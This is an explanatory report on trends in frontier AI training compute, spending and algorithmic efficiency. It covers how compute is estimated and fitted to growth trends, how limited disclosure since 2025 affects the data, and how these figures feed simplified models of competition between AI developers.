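# Trends in frontier AI training compute and cost, and their use in models of AI competition

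## What do these trends measure, and why does a model of AI competition need them?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. For more than a decade, the leading developers have increased it several-fold each year. Their spending has risen with it, and researchers have kept finding ways to get the same result with less compute. Published estimates give a rate for each of these trends. Many people who build simplified mathematical models of how rival companies or countries compete to lead in AI take their numbers from these estimates.

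Anyone modelling AI competition has to know how fast each rival advances, what it costs to keep up, and how quickly a laggard closes the gap. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that collects data on AI development, estimates on its *AI scaling* page that spending on compute in late 2026 is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If OpenAI hypothetically spent twice as much as Anthropic today and these rates held, the ratio between their budgets would shrink by a factor of 4/3 each year, and Anthropic would draw level after about two years and five months. It is harder to predict whether its models would draw level on the same date, because both companies use part of that compute to serve customers, both gain from cheaper chips and better algorithms, and each learns from the other. A usable model of competition has to separate these effects and estimate the size of each.

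### Training runs, FLOP and scaling laws

A modern AI model is a neural network with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a training run, computers feed the network data and repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve its predictions. For a language model, the data is mostly text cut into word fragments, called tokens. Once the run is finished, the developer can copy the final parameter values at almost no cost. For that reason, *GATE* (2025), Epoch's economic model of AI automation, treats training as a fixed cost, much like research, and inference (running the finished model for users) as a cost that recurs with every use. In a race, a developer therefore pays for the whole training run before it knows whether it has come first.

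Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For the usual kind of language model, Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide gives the rule of thumb that training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, each parameter takes roughly two operations to make the prediction and four more to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

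FLOP measure the amount of computation, while chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, reaches about 10^15 FLOP per second. At full speed, one H100 would take about 190 years to complete that run, and ten thousand would take a week. Large runs typically reach only 30–50% of the chips' full speed, so the run would actually take ten thousand chips roughly two or three weeks.

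More training compute has tended to produce more capable models, and scaling laws describe this relationship. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls as a power law in compute. Some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Their exponent for compute is about 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and cutting it by another 11% takes ten times as much compute again.

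Evidence from tests of knowledge and reasoning counts for more here than evidence from loss, because customers don't choose a model for its loss. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models from late 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ten times the training compute raised the log-odds of the score by 0.79, enough to lift a model from 50% to about 69%. For the best models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The data exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and predate today's leading systems.

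Compute also predicts the performance of any single release only loosely, and is a better guide to the best performance a developer can reach. Mertens and colleagues found that one company can train two models that differ more than fortyfold in how efficiently they use compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that the best score developers reach after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable one, rises fairly steadily with compute. Among raw models, however, a larger one sometimes scores below a smaller one.

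### From dollars to effective compute

A developer starts with money, money buys FLOP, and algorithms turn FLOP into performance. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write this chain as p = f_a(f_h(i)). Here i is the investment in dollars, f_h converts it into FLOP, and f_a converts the FLOP into performance p. Most work on trends uses a simpler version in which both conversions are plain multipliers:

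**effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency**

Algorithmic efficiency is a pure number that the analyst sets to 1 in some base year. If today's methods need a third of the FLOP that base-year methods needed for the same result, efficiency is 3, and a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 3 × 10^25 effective FLOP. OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) already combined spending, hardware gains and algorithmic gains in one graph of effective compute. The measured gains include those from better training data, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, so "algorithmic" is something of a misnomer.

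Since the three quantities multiply, their yearly growth factors multiply too. In an invented example, spending doubles each year, a dollar buys 1.5 times as many FLOP, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 3 = 9 in one year and 81 in two. Many charts use orders of magnitude because logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. A yearly growth factor of g corresponds to a doubling time of 12 × log 2 / log g months.

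| Invented trend | Growth factor per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 2 | 0.301 | 12 months |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.5 | 0.176 | 20.5 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 | 0.477 | 7.6 months |
| Effective compute | 9 | 0.954 | 3.8 months |

The values in the middle column can be added together, unlike the doubling times, and they also give each trend's share of the growth. Here algorithms account for exactly half, since log 3 is half of log 9.

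Real figures fit the identity closely. On Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, training costs grow 3.5 times a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49 times. Multiplying these gives 5.2, close to the measured growth in training compute of 5 times a year. The match is only rough support, because the compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip trend in 2023. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses the identity in reverse, dividing compute growth of 5 by hardware growth of 1.4 to estimate investment growth of 3.57. This estimate includes the errors of both inputs, and multiplying it by 1.4 doesn't test the identity, because the result is 5 by construction.

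The last multiplier, algorithmic efficiency, is the least reliable. Using a single figure for it assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. Epoch AI calls this assumption oversimplified, since some methods appear to save far more at large scale. Where that holds, the efficiency gain depends on the size of the run, so the leader in a race benefits more from a published discovery than a smaller rival does.

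### What goes into a model and what comes out

There have been too few races between AI developers to estimate statistically how they work. Modellers instead calibrate, which means setting a model's parameters from outside measurements so that its results have realistic sizes. The practice comes from economics. Dawkins, Srinivasan and Whalley (2001), in *Calibration*, contrast it with econometric estimation, because calibration calculates parameter values that are consistent with the data rather than inferring them by statistical methods. Prescott and Kydland (1994), in *The Computational Experiment*, explain that economists can build an artificial economy and compute how its people behave, whereas nobody can run experiments on a whole national economy. The same reason for using models applies to AI.

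Economists call a quantity exogenous if the modeller sets it and endogenous if the model calculates it. The same quantity can be exogenous in one model and endogenous in another. Gundlach and colleagues assume algorithmic progress of 2.8 times a year, regardless of budgets. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), algorithmic progress depends on how much compute developers use for experiments, and in *GATE* both chips and algorithms improve at rates that depend on research spending.

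The choice changes the predicted effect of a slowdown. With the invented numbers, if spending stops growing and technology is exogenous, effective compute still grows 4.5 times a year (1.5 × 3). If algorithms improve only as fast as experiments allow, the spending freeze slows their progress too, and effective compute grows less than 4.5 times a year. The accounting identity holds in both cases because it describes only how the factors combine, not what causes them to change.

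Confusing the two kinds of quantity leads to circular results. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a model of a leading and a following country, guards against this by marking every number as assumed, fitted or implied. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, then fits the follower's own research speed and its rate of learning from the leader so that a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has halted. These values imply that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's knowledge. The twelve months was a target used to fit the model, so citing it as a finding would be circular. The 81% follows from the model's set-up and has not been measured.

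### Two developers and one prize

The simplest useful model of competition has a leader and a follower with yearly training budgets S_L and S_F. Both buy the same chips at the same prices and know the same algorithms, so each one's effective compute is its budget multiplied by the same H × A (FLOP per dollar times algorithmic efficiency). Whoever first completes a run of a given size wins a prize worth V, such as a dominant market position. In this example, the leader's budget is four times the follower's. The invented growth rates are the same as before, so each year budgets double and H × A grows by a factor of 4.5.

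The growth rate of effective compute determines how soon the leader can reach the prize. The leader's effective compute grows ninefold a year. If the prize requires a training run with 81 times the effective compute of the leader's current one, the leader will reach it in log 81 / log 9 = 2 years. If its budget stayed flat, it would take 2.9 years.

A capability that costs $1 billion to train today costs about $220 million in a year and $49 million in two, because the cost falls by a factor of H × A, or about 4.5, each year. Over the same period, the cost of training a frontier model rises from $1 billion to $2 billion after one year and $4 billion after two. Pilz and colleagues call the fall in the price of a fixed result the access effect, and the rise in what a fixed budget achieves the performance effect. The same improvements produce both, so newcomers can keep reaching old capabilities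 while the leader stays ahead. A modeller has to choose the cost of entry that fits the prize, since that cost falls for a company that can stay in business with last year's capability and rises for one that must be first.

*Catch-up.* If both budgets double every year, the follower reaches the leader's present position after log 4 / log 9 = 0.63 years, or 7.6 months. If the follower's budget stays flat while the leader's keeps doubling, it needs 11 months. A year later, the leader outspends it eight to one, and the lead time has grown to almost 17 months. Faster shared progress shortens the lead time even when the ratio of budgets doesn't change.

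So far the budgets have been taken as given. Suppose instead that two equally placed developers choose them, and that each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined effective compute. The multiplier H × A is in both the numerator and the denominator of that share, so it cancels, and developer 1's chance of winning is S_1 / (S_1 + S_2). Developer 1 chooses S_1 to maximise V × S_1 / (S_1 + S_2) − S_1, where V is the value of the prize, and developer 2 does the same with the labels swapped. In equilibrium each spends V/4. For a prize of $100 billion, each spends $25 billion, whatever the rate of progress in chips or algorithms. In this version of the model, the technology trends determine when things happen and how many months a lead is worth, but they don't affect how much the rivals spend.

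They regain that influence once developers no longer share the same technology, or once the prize requires an absolute level of capability that a developer may be unable to afford. The evidence on whether developers share the same technology is mixed. Mertens and colleagues estimate that some developers, mainly with smaller models, get up to 61 times as much out of a unit of compute as others, but at the frontier such advantages matter little compared with scale.

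The prize can take other forms. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), developers invest to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible. In an extension of *Power Couple?* (2026), two developers choose their capabilities and then their prices.

### Who publishes the figures

Most of the numbers come from Epoch AI, founded in 2021. Its *AI Models* database grew out of a single paper on compute trends and by late November 2026 covered more than 3,700 models dating back to 1950. Epoch's staff copy training compute figures from publications when developers disclose them and estimate them otherwise. They label each record by whether its figure may be off by a factor of 3, 10 or about 30 in either direction.

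The other regular source is academic research, mainly from MIT FutureTech, Neil Thompson's research group. Thompson co-wrote both the "secret sauce" and the "meek models" papers. The two sources overlap. Thompson and Epoch researchers together wrote the estimate of algorithmic progress that Gundlach and colleagues use in their model. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another MIT paper, uses an Epoch figure to subtract hardware gains from the fall in AI prices. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes its rate for chips from Epoch and its rate for algorithms from the joint estimate.

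Mertens and colleagues are a partial exception. They started with a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and collected the token counts largely by hand. For big closed models, they had to use outside estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, but their main results hold without those estimates.

Papers that draw on the same records can share the same errors, so agreement between them is weak confirmation. If every compute estimate in the database were three times too high, the growth rate would be unaffected, but an error that increases over time would distort it. If estimates for the newest models, about which developers disclose least, were three times too high and those for models five years older were right, the yearly growth factor would be too high by a factor of the fifth root of 3, or about 1.25. Reported growth of 5 times a year would then really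 be about 4 times a year.

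## How fast has frontier training compute grown, and how is that calculated?

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (Epoch AI's 90% interval is 4x to 6x). Many of the underlying compute figures are rough estimates, and the growth rate also depends on which models and years are included.

### Estimating one model's compute

The most direct method is to count operations. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a good test because Meta disclosed so much about it. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's Llama Team reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The rule of 6 × parameters × tokens then gives:

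6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25. The match proves little, since Meta may have used the same rule.

The rule leaves out some arithmetic, mainly comparisons between tokens in the same passage. In its instructions for measuring training speed, NVIDIA gives a figure of 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP per 8,192-token passage for this model, 9% more than the rule's estimate. On that basis, the total would be 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

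Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so it uses all its parameters for every token. Many newer models are sparse, which means they contain groups of parameters called experts and use only a few of these groups for each token. For sparse models, analysts apply the rule only to the active parameters, the ones used for each token. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does this. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. If Alibaba trained it on the 36 trillion tokens that *ÜberWeb* lists for smaller Qwen3 models, the rule gives 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the figure in Epoch AI's table. Counting all 235 billion parameters would give 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than ten times too high and would place the model above Llama 3.1 405B.

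The other main method starts from the hardware:

**training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation**

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that reproduces Meta's documentation, lists 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405B model. According to NVIDIA, an H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. If Meta used that format, its chips could have performed 30.84 million × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 = 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP at full speed. At the usual utilisation of 30–50%, they would have performed between 3.3 and 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

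| Estimate for Llama 3.1 405B | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Operations, by the rule of six | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Operations, with NVIDIA's fuller count | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Chip time at 30% utilisation | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Chip time at 40% utilisation | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| Chip time at 50% utilisation | 5.5 × 10^25 |

At 40% utilisation, the hardware estimate is 16% higher than the simple operation count, and the two would match at 34.5%. Part of the gap may arise because the operation count covers only the 15.6 trillion tokens of pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text, whereas the chip hours may also include later stages.

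Small errors in interpreting hardware data can change an estimate more than the choice of method. Meta used 39.3 million GPU-hours for all three sizes of Llama 3.1 together, and attributing that total to the largest model would overstate its compute by 27%. Using the H100's peak speed for 8-bit numbers would double the result. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers didn't report their number format or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits. Those two unknowns could change the estimate fourfold.

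A developer's utilisation figure doesn't help to check an operation count, because the developer normally calculates one from the other. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) shows the calculation for LLaMA 65B, an earlier Meta model. Each chip processed about 380 tokens per second. Multiplying that speed by the FLOP needed per token, and dividing by the chip's peak speed, gives a utilisation of 49%. Multiplying the total chip time by the peak speed and by 49% therefore just gives back the original operation count. An independent check requires a utilisation figure from other, similar runs.

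Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* applies both methods to a few models with enough published detail, and finds that the estimates differ by at most a factor of 1.7. Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, because utilisation is hard for outsiders to estimate. With either method, it includes the released model's pre-training but not the trial runs developers make while settling on a design.

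For some important models, outsiders know neither the number of parameters nor the chip hours, so Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each of many benchmarks, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the score of the model in question, combines the results, and adjusts for anything known about the developer's hardware. Epoch AI estimated the compute of 11 models this way in early 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

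This method assumes that the developer gets about as much out of each FLOP as the developers of the comparison models do. A developer with better algorithms will seem to have used more compute than it did. The estimates therefore can't be used to measure a developer's efficiency, and Epoch advises leaving them out of any study of how compute affects scores.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, shows how wide the uncertainty can be. Epoch estimates that its training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the run. Epoch labels this estimate "Speculative", its least certain category, so the 90% range runs from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The top of that range is above Epoch's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, the largest training run Epoch knows of.

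### Fitting a line

To turn such estimates into a growth rate, analysts plot the logarithm of each model's compute against its release date and fit a straight line:

log10(compute) = a + b × release date in years

The slope b is the growth in orders of magnitude per year, and 10^b is the yearly growth factor. The usual fit, least squares, picks the line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the models and the line. Here it is for five well-known models, with compute from Epoch AI's table:

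| Model | Release | Estimated FLOP | Value on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2.6 × 10^23 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^26 |

The slope is 0.642 orders of magnitude per year, so training compute grows 4.4-fold each year. Leaving out GPT-3 raises that factor to 4.8. A handful of famous models is too few to estimate the trend reliably, and record-breaking runs are a poor sample even when there are more of them. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) warn in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that outliers tend to dominate a trend in records.

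Published trends therefore use larger groups, and the choice of group strongly affects the result. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counts a model as notable if it improved on the best result in a recognised benchmark, drew more than 1,000 citations, had historical relevance or came into wide use. This includes small academic systems as well as large commercial ones. Epoch counts a model as frontier if its training compute was among the ten largest at the time of its release, so the threshold rises as models grow. A fixed threshold, such as 10^23 FLOP, would bias the trend downwards, because only the very largest models would meet it in early years, while mid-sized ones would also meet it in later years.

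Sevilla and colleagues made the first large study of this kind. They found that training compute doubled every 21 months from 1952 to 2009, or grew about 1.5x a year. For 98 models from 2010 to early 2022, it doubled every 5.6 months, or grew 4.4x a year. Sevilla and Roldán (2024), in Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, repeated the analysis with more than three times as many models. The table compares their results with earlier and later ones.

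| Models | Window | Growth factor per year | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to early 2022 | 4.4 | 3.8–5.3 (95%) | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 | 3.7–4.6 | Sevilla and Roldán |
| Notable | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4 | 1.5–11.8 | Sevilla and Roldán |
| Notable | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.7 | 4.3–5.2 | Epoch AI |
| Top 10 | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 | 4.9–5.7 | Sevilla and Roldán |
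| Top 10, without two outliers | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 | 3.6–4.9 | Sevilla and Roldán |
| Notable, language only | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 | 7.4–12.2 | Sevilla and Roldán |
| Top 10, language only | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 | 3.1–7.3 | Sevilla and Roldán |
| Top 5, language only | since 2020 | 5 | 4–6 | Epoch AI |

The intervals are 90% unless marked otherwise, though Sevilla and Roldán label the one for the top ten language models 90% in one place and 80% in another. The current estimate for the top five rests on few disclosed figures after early 2025. For the 2025 result on notable models, Epoch's headline figure is 4.4x, but the underlying regression gives 4.7x. Compounding these two rates over five years gives results that differ by almost 40%.

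The highest growth rate in the table, 9.5x for notable language models, is the least suitable for modeling a race at the frontier because it includes a one-time catch-up. Language models started out far smaller than the largest systems of other kinds and caught up around 2020. After that, the growth of the largest language models fell to about 5x.

The number of models counted as the frontier has little effect on the estimated growth rate. Sevilla and Roldán tried every number from 5 to 20, and the annual growth factor stayed between 5.15 and 5.44. The type of rule used to select the models has a larger effect. The 2022 study defined large-scale models by how far their training compute exceeded the average for models released around the same time. Applying that definition to the 2024 data gives growth of 3.7x a year since 2010, compared with 5.3x for the top ten models.

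### What the interval covers

The intervals in the table show the uncertainty in the slope, assuming that growth followed a straight line on the logarithmic plot. Analysts calculate them from the standard error of the slope or by bootstrapping. To bootstrap, they randomly draw a new sample of the same size from the list of models, so that some models appear more than once and others not at all, and fit the line again. They repeat this about a thousand times and report a range such as the middle 90% of the slopes.

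Short windows give imprecise estimates of the growth rate. If n models are spread evenly over W years, and s is their typical distance from the trend line, the standard error of the slope is about 3.5 × s / (W × √n). Halving the window would double the error if the number of models stayed the same, but it usually halves that number too, so the error grows by a factor of about 2.8.

Sevilla and Roldán's estimate was much less precise when they looked only at models released since their previous study, from February 2022 to May 2024. That period is less than a sixth as long as the full one, and its interval for annual growth, 1.5x to 11.8x, is more than nine times as wide on a logarithmic scale. Compute doubles every 20 months at the low end and in under three and a half months at the high end. Over three years, the low end means a 3.4-fold increase and the high end a 1,600-fold increase, whereas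 the interval from the full period gives between 51-fold and 97-fold.

Sevilla and Roldán conclude that the trend has held, and the central estimate of 4.4x fits that conclusion. But the interval is so wide that growth could have halved or doubled without the data showing it. Two years of notable models are too little data to show whether compute growth has recently changed.

Even a narrow interval leaves out several kinds of uncertainty. It partly covers random errors in the compute estimates, because those errors scatter the models around the line and widen the interval. Sevilla and colleagues went further and multiplied each estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 before fitting. Neither approach removes a bias that grows over time, and Epoch AI says it assumes its estimates are unbiased.

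A change in the growth rate can be an even bigger problem. Fitting a single straight line to the top ten models since 2010 gives growth of 5.3x a year, with an interval of 4.9x to 5.7x. When Sevilla and Roldán allowed the slope to change, they found that growth had slowed around 2018 to 4.2x a year, with an interval of 3.6x to 4.9x. A modeller who took 5.3x as the current rate and trusted its interval would have ruled out Sevilla and Roldán's best estimate of recent growth.

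The evidence for a slowdown is strong, as a line with a bend fit better than a straight line in all of the resampled data sets. The size of the slowdown is less certain because it depends on whether the data include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems from Google DeepMind that used most of their compute to simulate games. Both used far more compute than was typical at the time, so including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards, and lowers the recent rate to 3.3x. Without them, the rate is 4.8x if the line can jump as well as bend. For notable models as a whole, no alternative fits clearly better than a straight line.

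The interval covers only the uncertainty in the slope. A range for a single future model also has to include the scatter of individual models around the trend line. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 on 15 March 2023, the same day that the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-40B, and GPT-4 used almost 90 times as much compute. Both are notable models in Epoch AI's table. Across the table's 428 models, release date accounts for only 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. The slope can still be known quite precisely because there are so many models.

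Growth estimates for individual companies would be the most useful for modeling competition, but they are the weakest. Sevilla and Roldán fitted separate trends to each company's largest models and found growth of 5.3x a year for OpenAI (2.5x to 10.2x), 4.9x for Google DeepMind (3.8x to 6.1x) and 7.1x for Meta (4.8x to 10.1x). The intervals overlap too much to support the conclusion that Meta was gaining on Google DeepMind by 45% a year, as the central estimates imply. For OpenAI, restricting the sample to its five flagship GPT models more than doubles the estimate to 10.9x, with an interval of 4x to 63x. Without other information, such as the developers' spending plans, giving all leading developers the same growth rate is therefore a better starting point than giving each its own.

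### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Training compute is the number of chips × training time × chip speed × utilisation, so it grows only if at least one of these grows. Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the first three for the top ten models since 2018, and found that the number of chips contributed most to the growth in compute.

| Source of growth | Growth factor per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
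|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | about 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | about 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | about 27% |

The shares refer to growth on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying the three factors together gives growth of 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x that Epoch measures for training compute directly. The difference comes mainly from gaps in the data: for some models Epoch knows the number of chips but not the length of the run, and for others the reverse. Among models for which Epoch knows all three factors, their product grows 4.3x a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from the direct figure. Utilisation also seems to have risen, by about 1.1x a year, but Epoch left it out of the split because it had only 22 data points.

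The split hardly changes when Epoch uses the top 5 or top 15 models instead of the top 10, although in the top 5 the share due to more chips rises from 40% to 48%. None of the differences between these groups is statistically significant, but with samples this small only a large difference would have been. Starting in 2017 or 2019 instead of 2018 also gives similar results. The largest change is in chip speed, which grows 1.6x a year from 2017 and 1.4x from 2018. The ranking of the three sources is less certain than their individual growth rates, because the ranges for chip count and run length overlap.

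The split matters for a model of competition because the three sources of growth require different things of a developer. To use more chips, the developer must buy or rent them, or take them from other work such as serving customers. Faster chips come from suppliers, and rivals can usually buy them too. A longer run gets more compute out of the same cluster but delays the release, and runs can't keep lengthening by half every year for long. If they stopped lengthening while the other two trends continued, training compute growth would fall from 4.2x to about 1.69 × 1.41 = 2.4x a year.

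## What is known about compute now that developers disclose little?

Public data on training compute is sparse for the period that matters most to a model of today's competition. Epoch AI says in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has limited data after early 2025 on closed frontier models, whose developers keep the parameters private. In late September 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still that of Grok 4, a fourteen-month-old model, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run would have grown about 6.5-fold in those fourteen months, to more than 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

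Either growth in training compute has slowed, or some developer has trained a much larger model whose compute outsiders can't estimate. Epoch AI's trends dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, doesn't show which is true, because it gives no compute figure for any closed model from 2026.

Capability is much easier to observe than training compute, because anyone with access to a model can test it. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on Epoch's combined capability index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Outsiders can measure differences of a few points between these models, but without disclosure they can't tell which used the most compute.

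### How missing models change the slope

Missing data don't always distort an estimated trend. Suppose frontier compute grows exactly fivefold a year, with one model released each year for seven years. If data for the last two models are missing, the other five still give a growth rate of 5x a year. The estimate becomes wrong when something else is substituted for the missing models, or when the trend changes during the period without data.

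| Invented case, with true growth of 5x for the first five years | Fitted growth factor |
|---|---|
| Last two models missing, trend unchanged | 5.0 |
| Models a tenth as large stand in for the last two | 3.3 |
| Unusually large runs, three times the typical size, stand in for the last two | 6.1 |
| Growth falls to 2x for the last two years, and those models are missing | 5.0 |

Epoch picks the top five from the models whose compute it can estimate, so smaller models can take the place of larger ones it can't estimate. If several large closed models are missing, a model that actually ranked ninth can enter the top five and lower the recent end of the trend line.

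Selective disclosure can also make the estimated trend too steep. Some developers advertise the size of their clusters, and if analysts can estimate compute only for the runs that developers publicize, the recent data will consist of unusually large runs. Filling the gaps from benchmark scores adds to the upward bias, since that method counts a developer's algorithmic gains as extra compute.

In the last row, the fit gives the old rate and doesn't show that growth has slowed. If analysts had known about all seven models, they would have found growth of 3.8x over the whole period, and the current rate would be only 2x. Nobody outside the companies knows which of these cases best describes 2025 and 2026. The fivefold figure is therefore safest as a measurement of 2020 to early 2025, and applying it to late 2026 is extrapolation.

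### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The newest model isn't always the one trained with the most compute. OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT. To continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, although Epoch doesn't know the exact figure for either model.

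The explanation is post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. They then found ways to train models to reason through problems, and a given percentage increase in post-training compute became at least as useful as the same percentage increase in pre-training compute. Epoch estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. For example, a model that took 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for post-training could be matched by one that took 10 and 1, about a ninth of the total compute. The estimate is rough because it draws on limited data and the saving varies between benchmarks.

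Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time. Post-training a larger model takes more compute and longer experiments, and it needs high-quality training tasks that developers have to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. If that account is right, competition led OpenAI to choose a smaller run that it could finish sooner, whereas a model of competition that assumes rivals always respond to pressure by training on more compute would predict a larger one.

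The compute used in the final training run is also a poor measure of OpenAI's total effort. Judging by reported spending, OpenAI's compute for research and development probably rose between the two releases, because the new methods required many experiments.

GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Growth of 5x a year would have meant a 56-fold increase over that period, whereas a threefold increase is about 1.6x a year. Both growth rates can be right, because the models with the most compute weren't always the most capable. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly beat the best models from other companies.

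A modeller therefore has to define "frontier" before choosing a growth rate. The fivefold trend describes the largest training runs. If the leader in a competition model is the developer with the most capable system, that trend greatly overstates how fast the leader's training compute grew from 2023 to 2025. The rest of the leader's progress came from better methods and from compute that the training total doesn't capture well.

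Epoch expected the pause in scaling to end once post-training used a large share of total training compute, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, but later that month Grok 4 was still the largest training run Epoch knew of. Either Astra used less compute than Grok 4, or outsiders had too little evidence to estimate how much it used.

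### Compute outside pre-training

Much of the new post-training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Epoch AI cites one estimate that developers could increase this compute tenfold every four months. If a developer started with 100 units of pre-training compute and 1 of reinforcement learning, and kept pre-training constant, the total would rise from 101 units to 110 after four months, 200 after eight and, if the developer could find that much compute, 1,100 after twelve. In the first eight months, reinforcement learning compute would grow a hundredfold while the total roughly doubled. Total training compute therefore understates how fast developers are scaling reinforcement learning early on, and its faster growth later can look like a sudden acceleration.

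Reinforcement learning also makes the standard ways of estimating compute less reliable. The rule of 6 × parameters × tokens counts only the operations needed to learn from existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model must first generate the text, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from that text takes another six. If the developer trained on only one attempt in ten, each token used for training would take 10 × 2 + 6 = 26 operations per parameter, more than four times what the rule gives. Estimates from chip time would instead be too high if they assumed the usual utilisation of 30–50%, because generating text one token at a time usually leaves more of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle than pre-training does.

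It has also become hard to decide which compute counts toward a model's training. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute spent on training the larger one. Including it counts the same training run again for every model that learns from the larger one, but leaving it out gives the smaller model a remarkably low total, and a rival without a large model would fail to copy it with that much compute.

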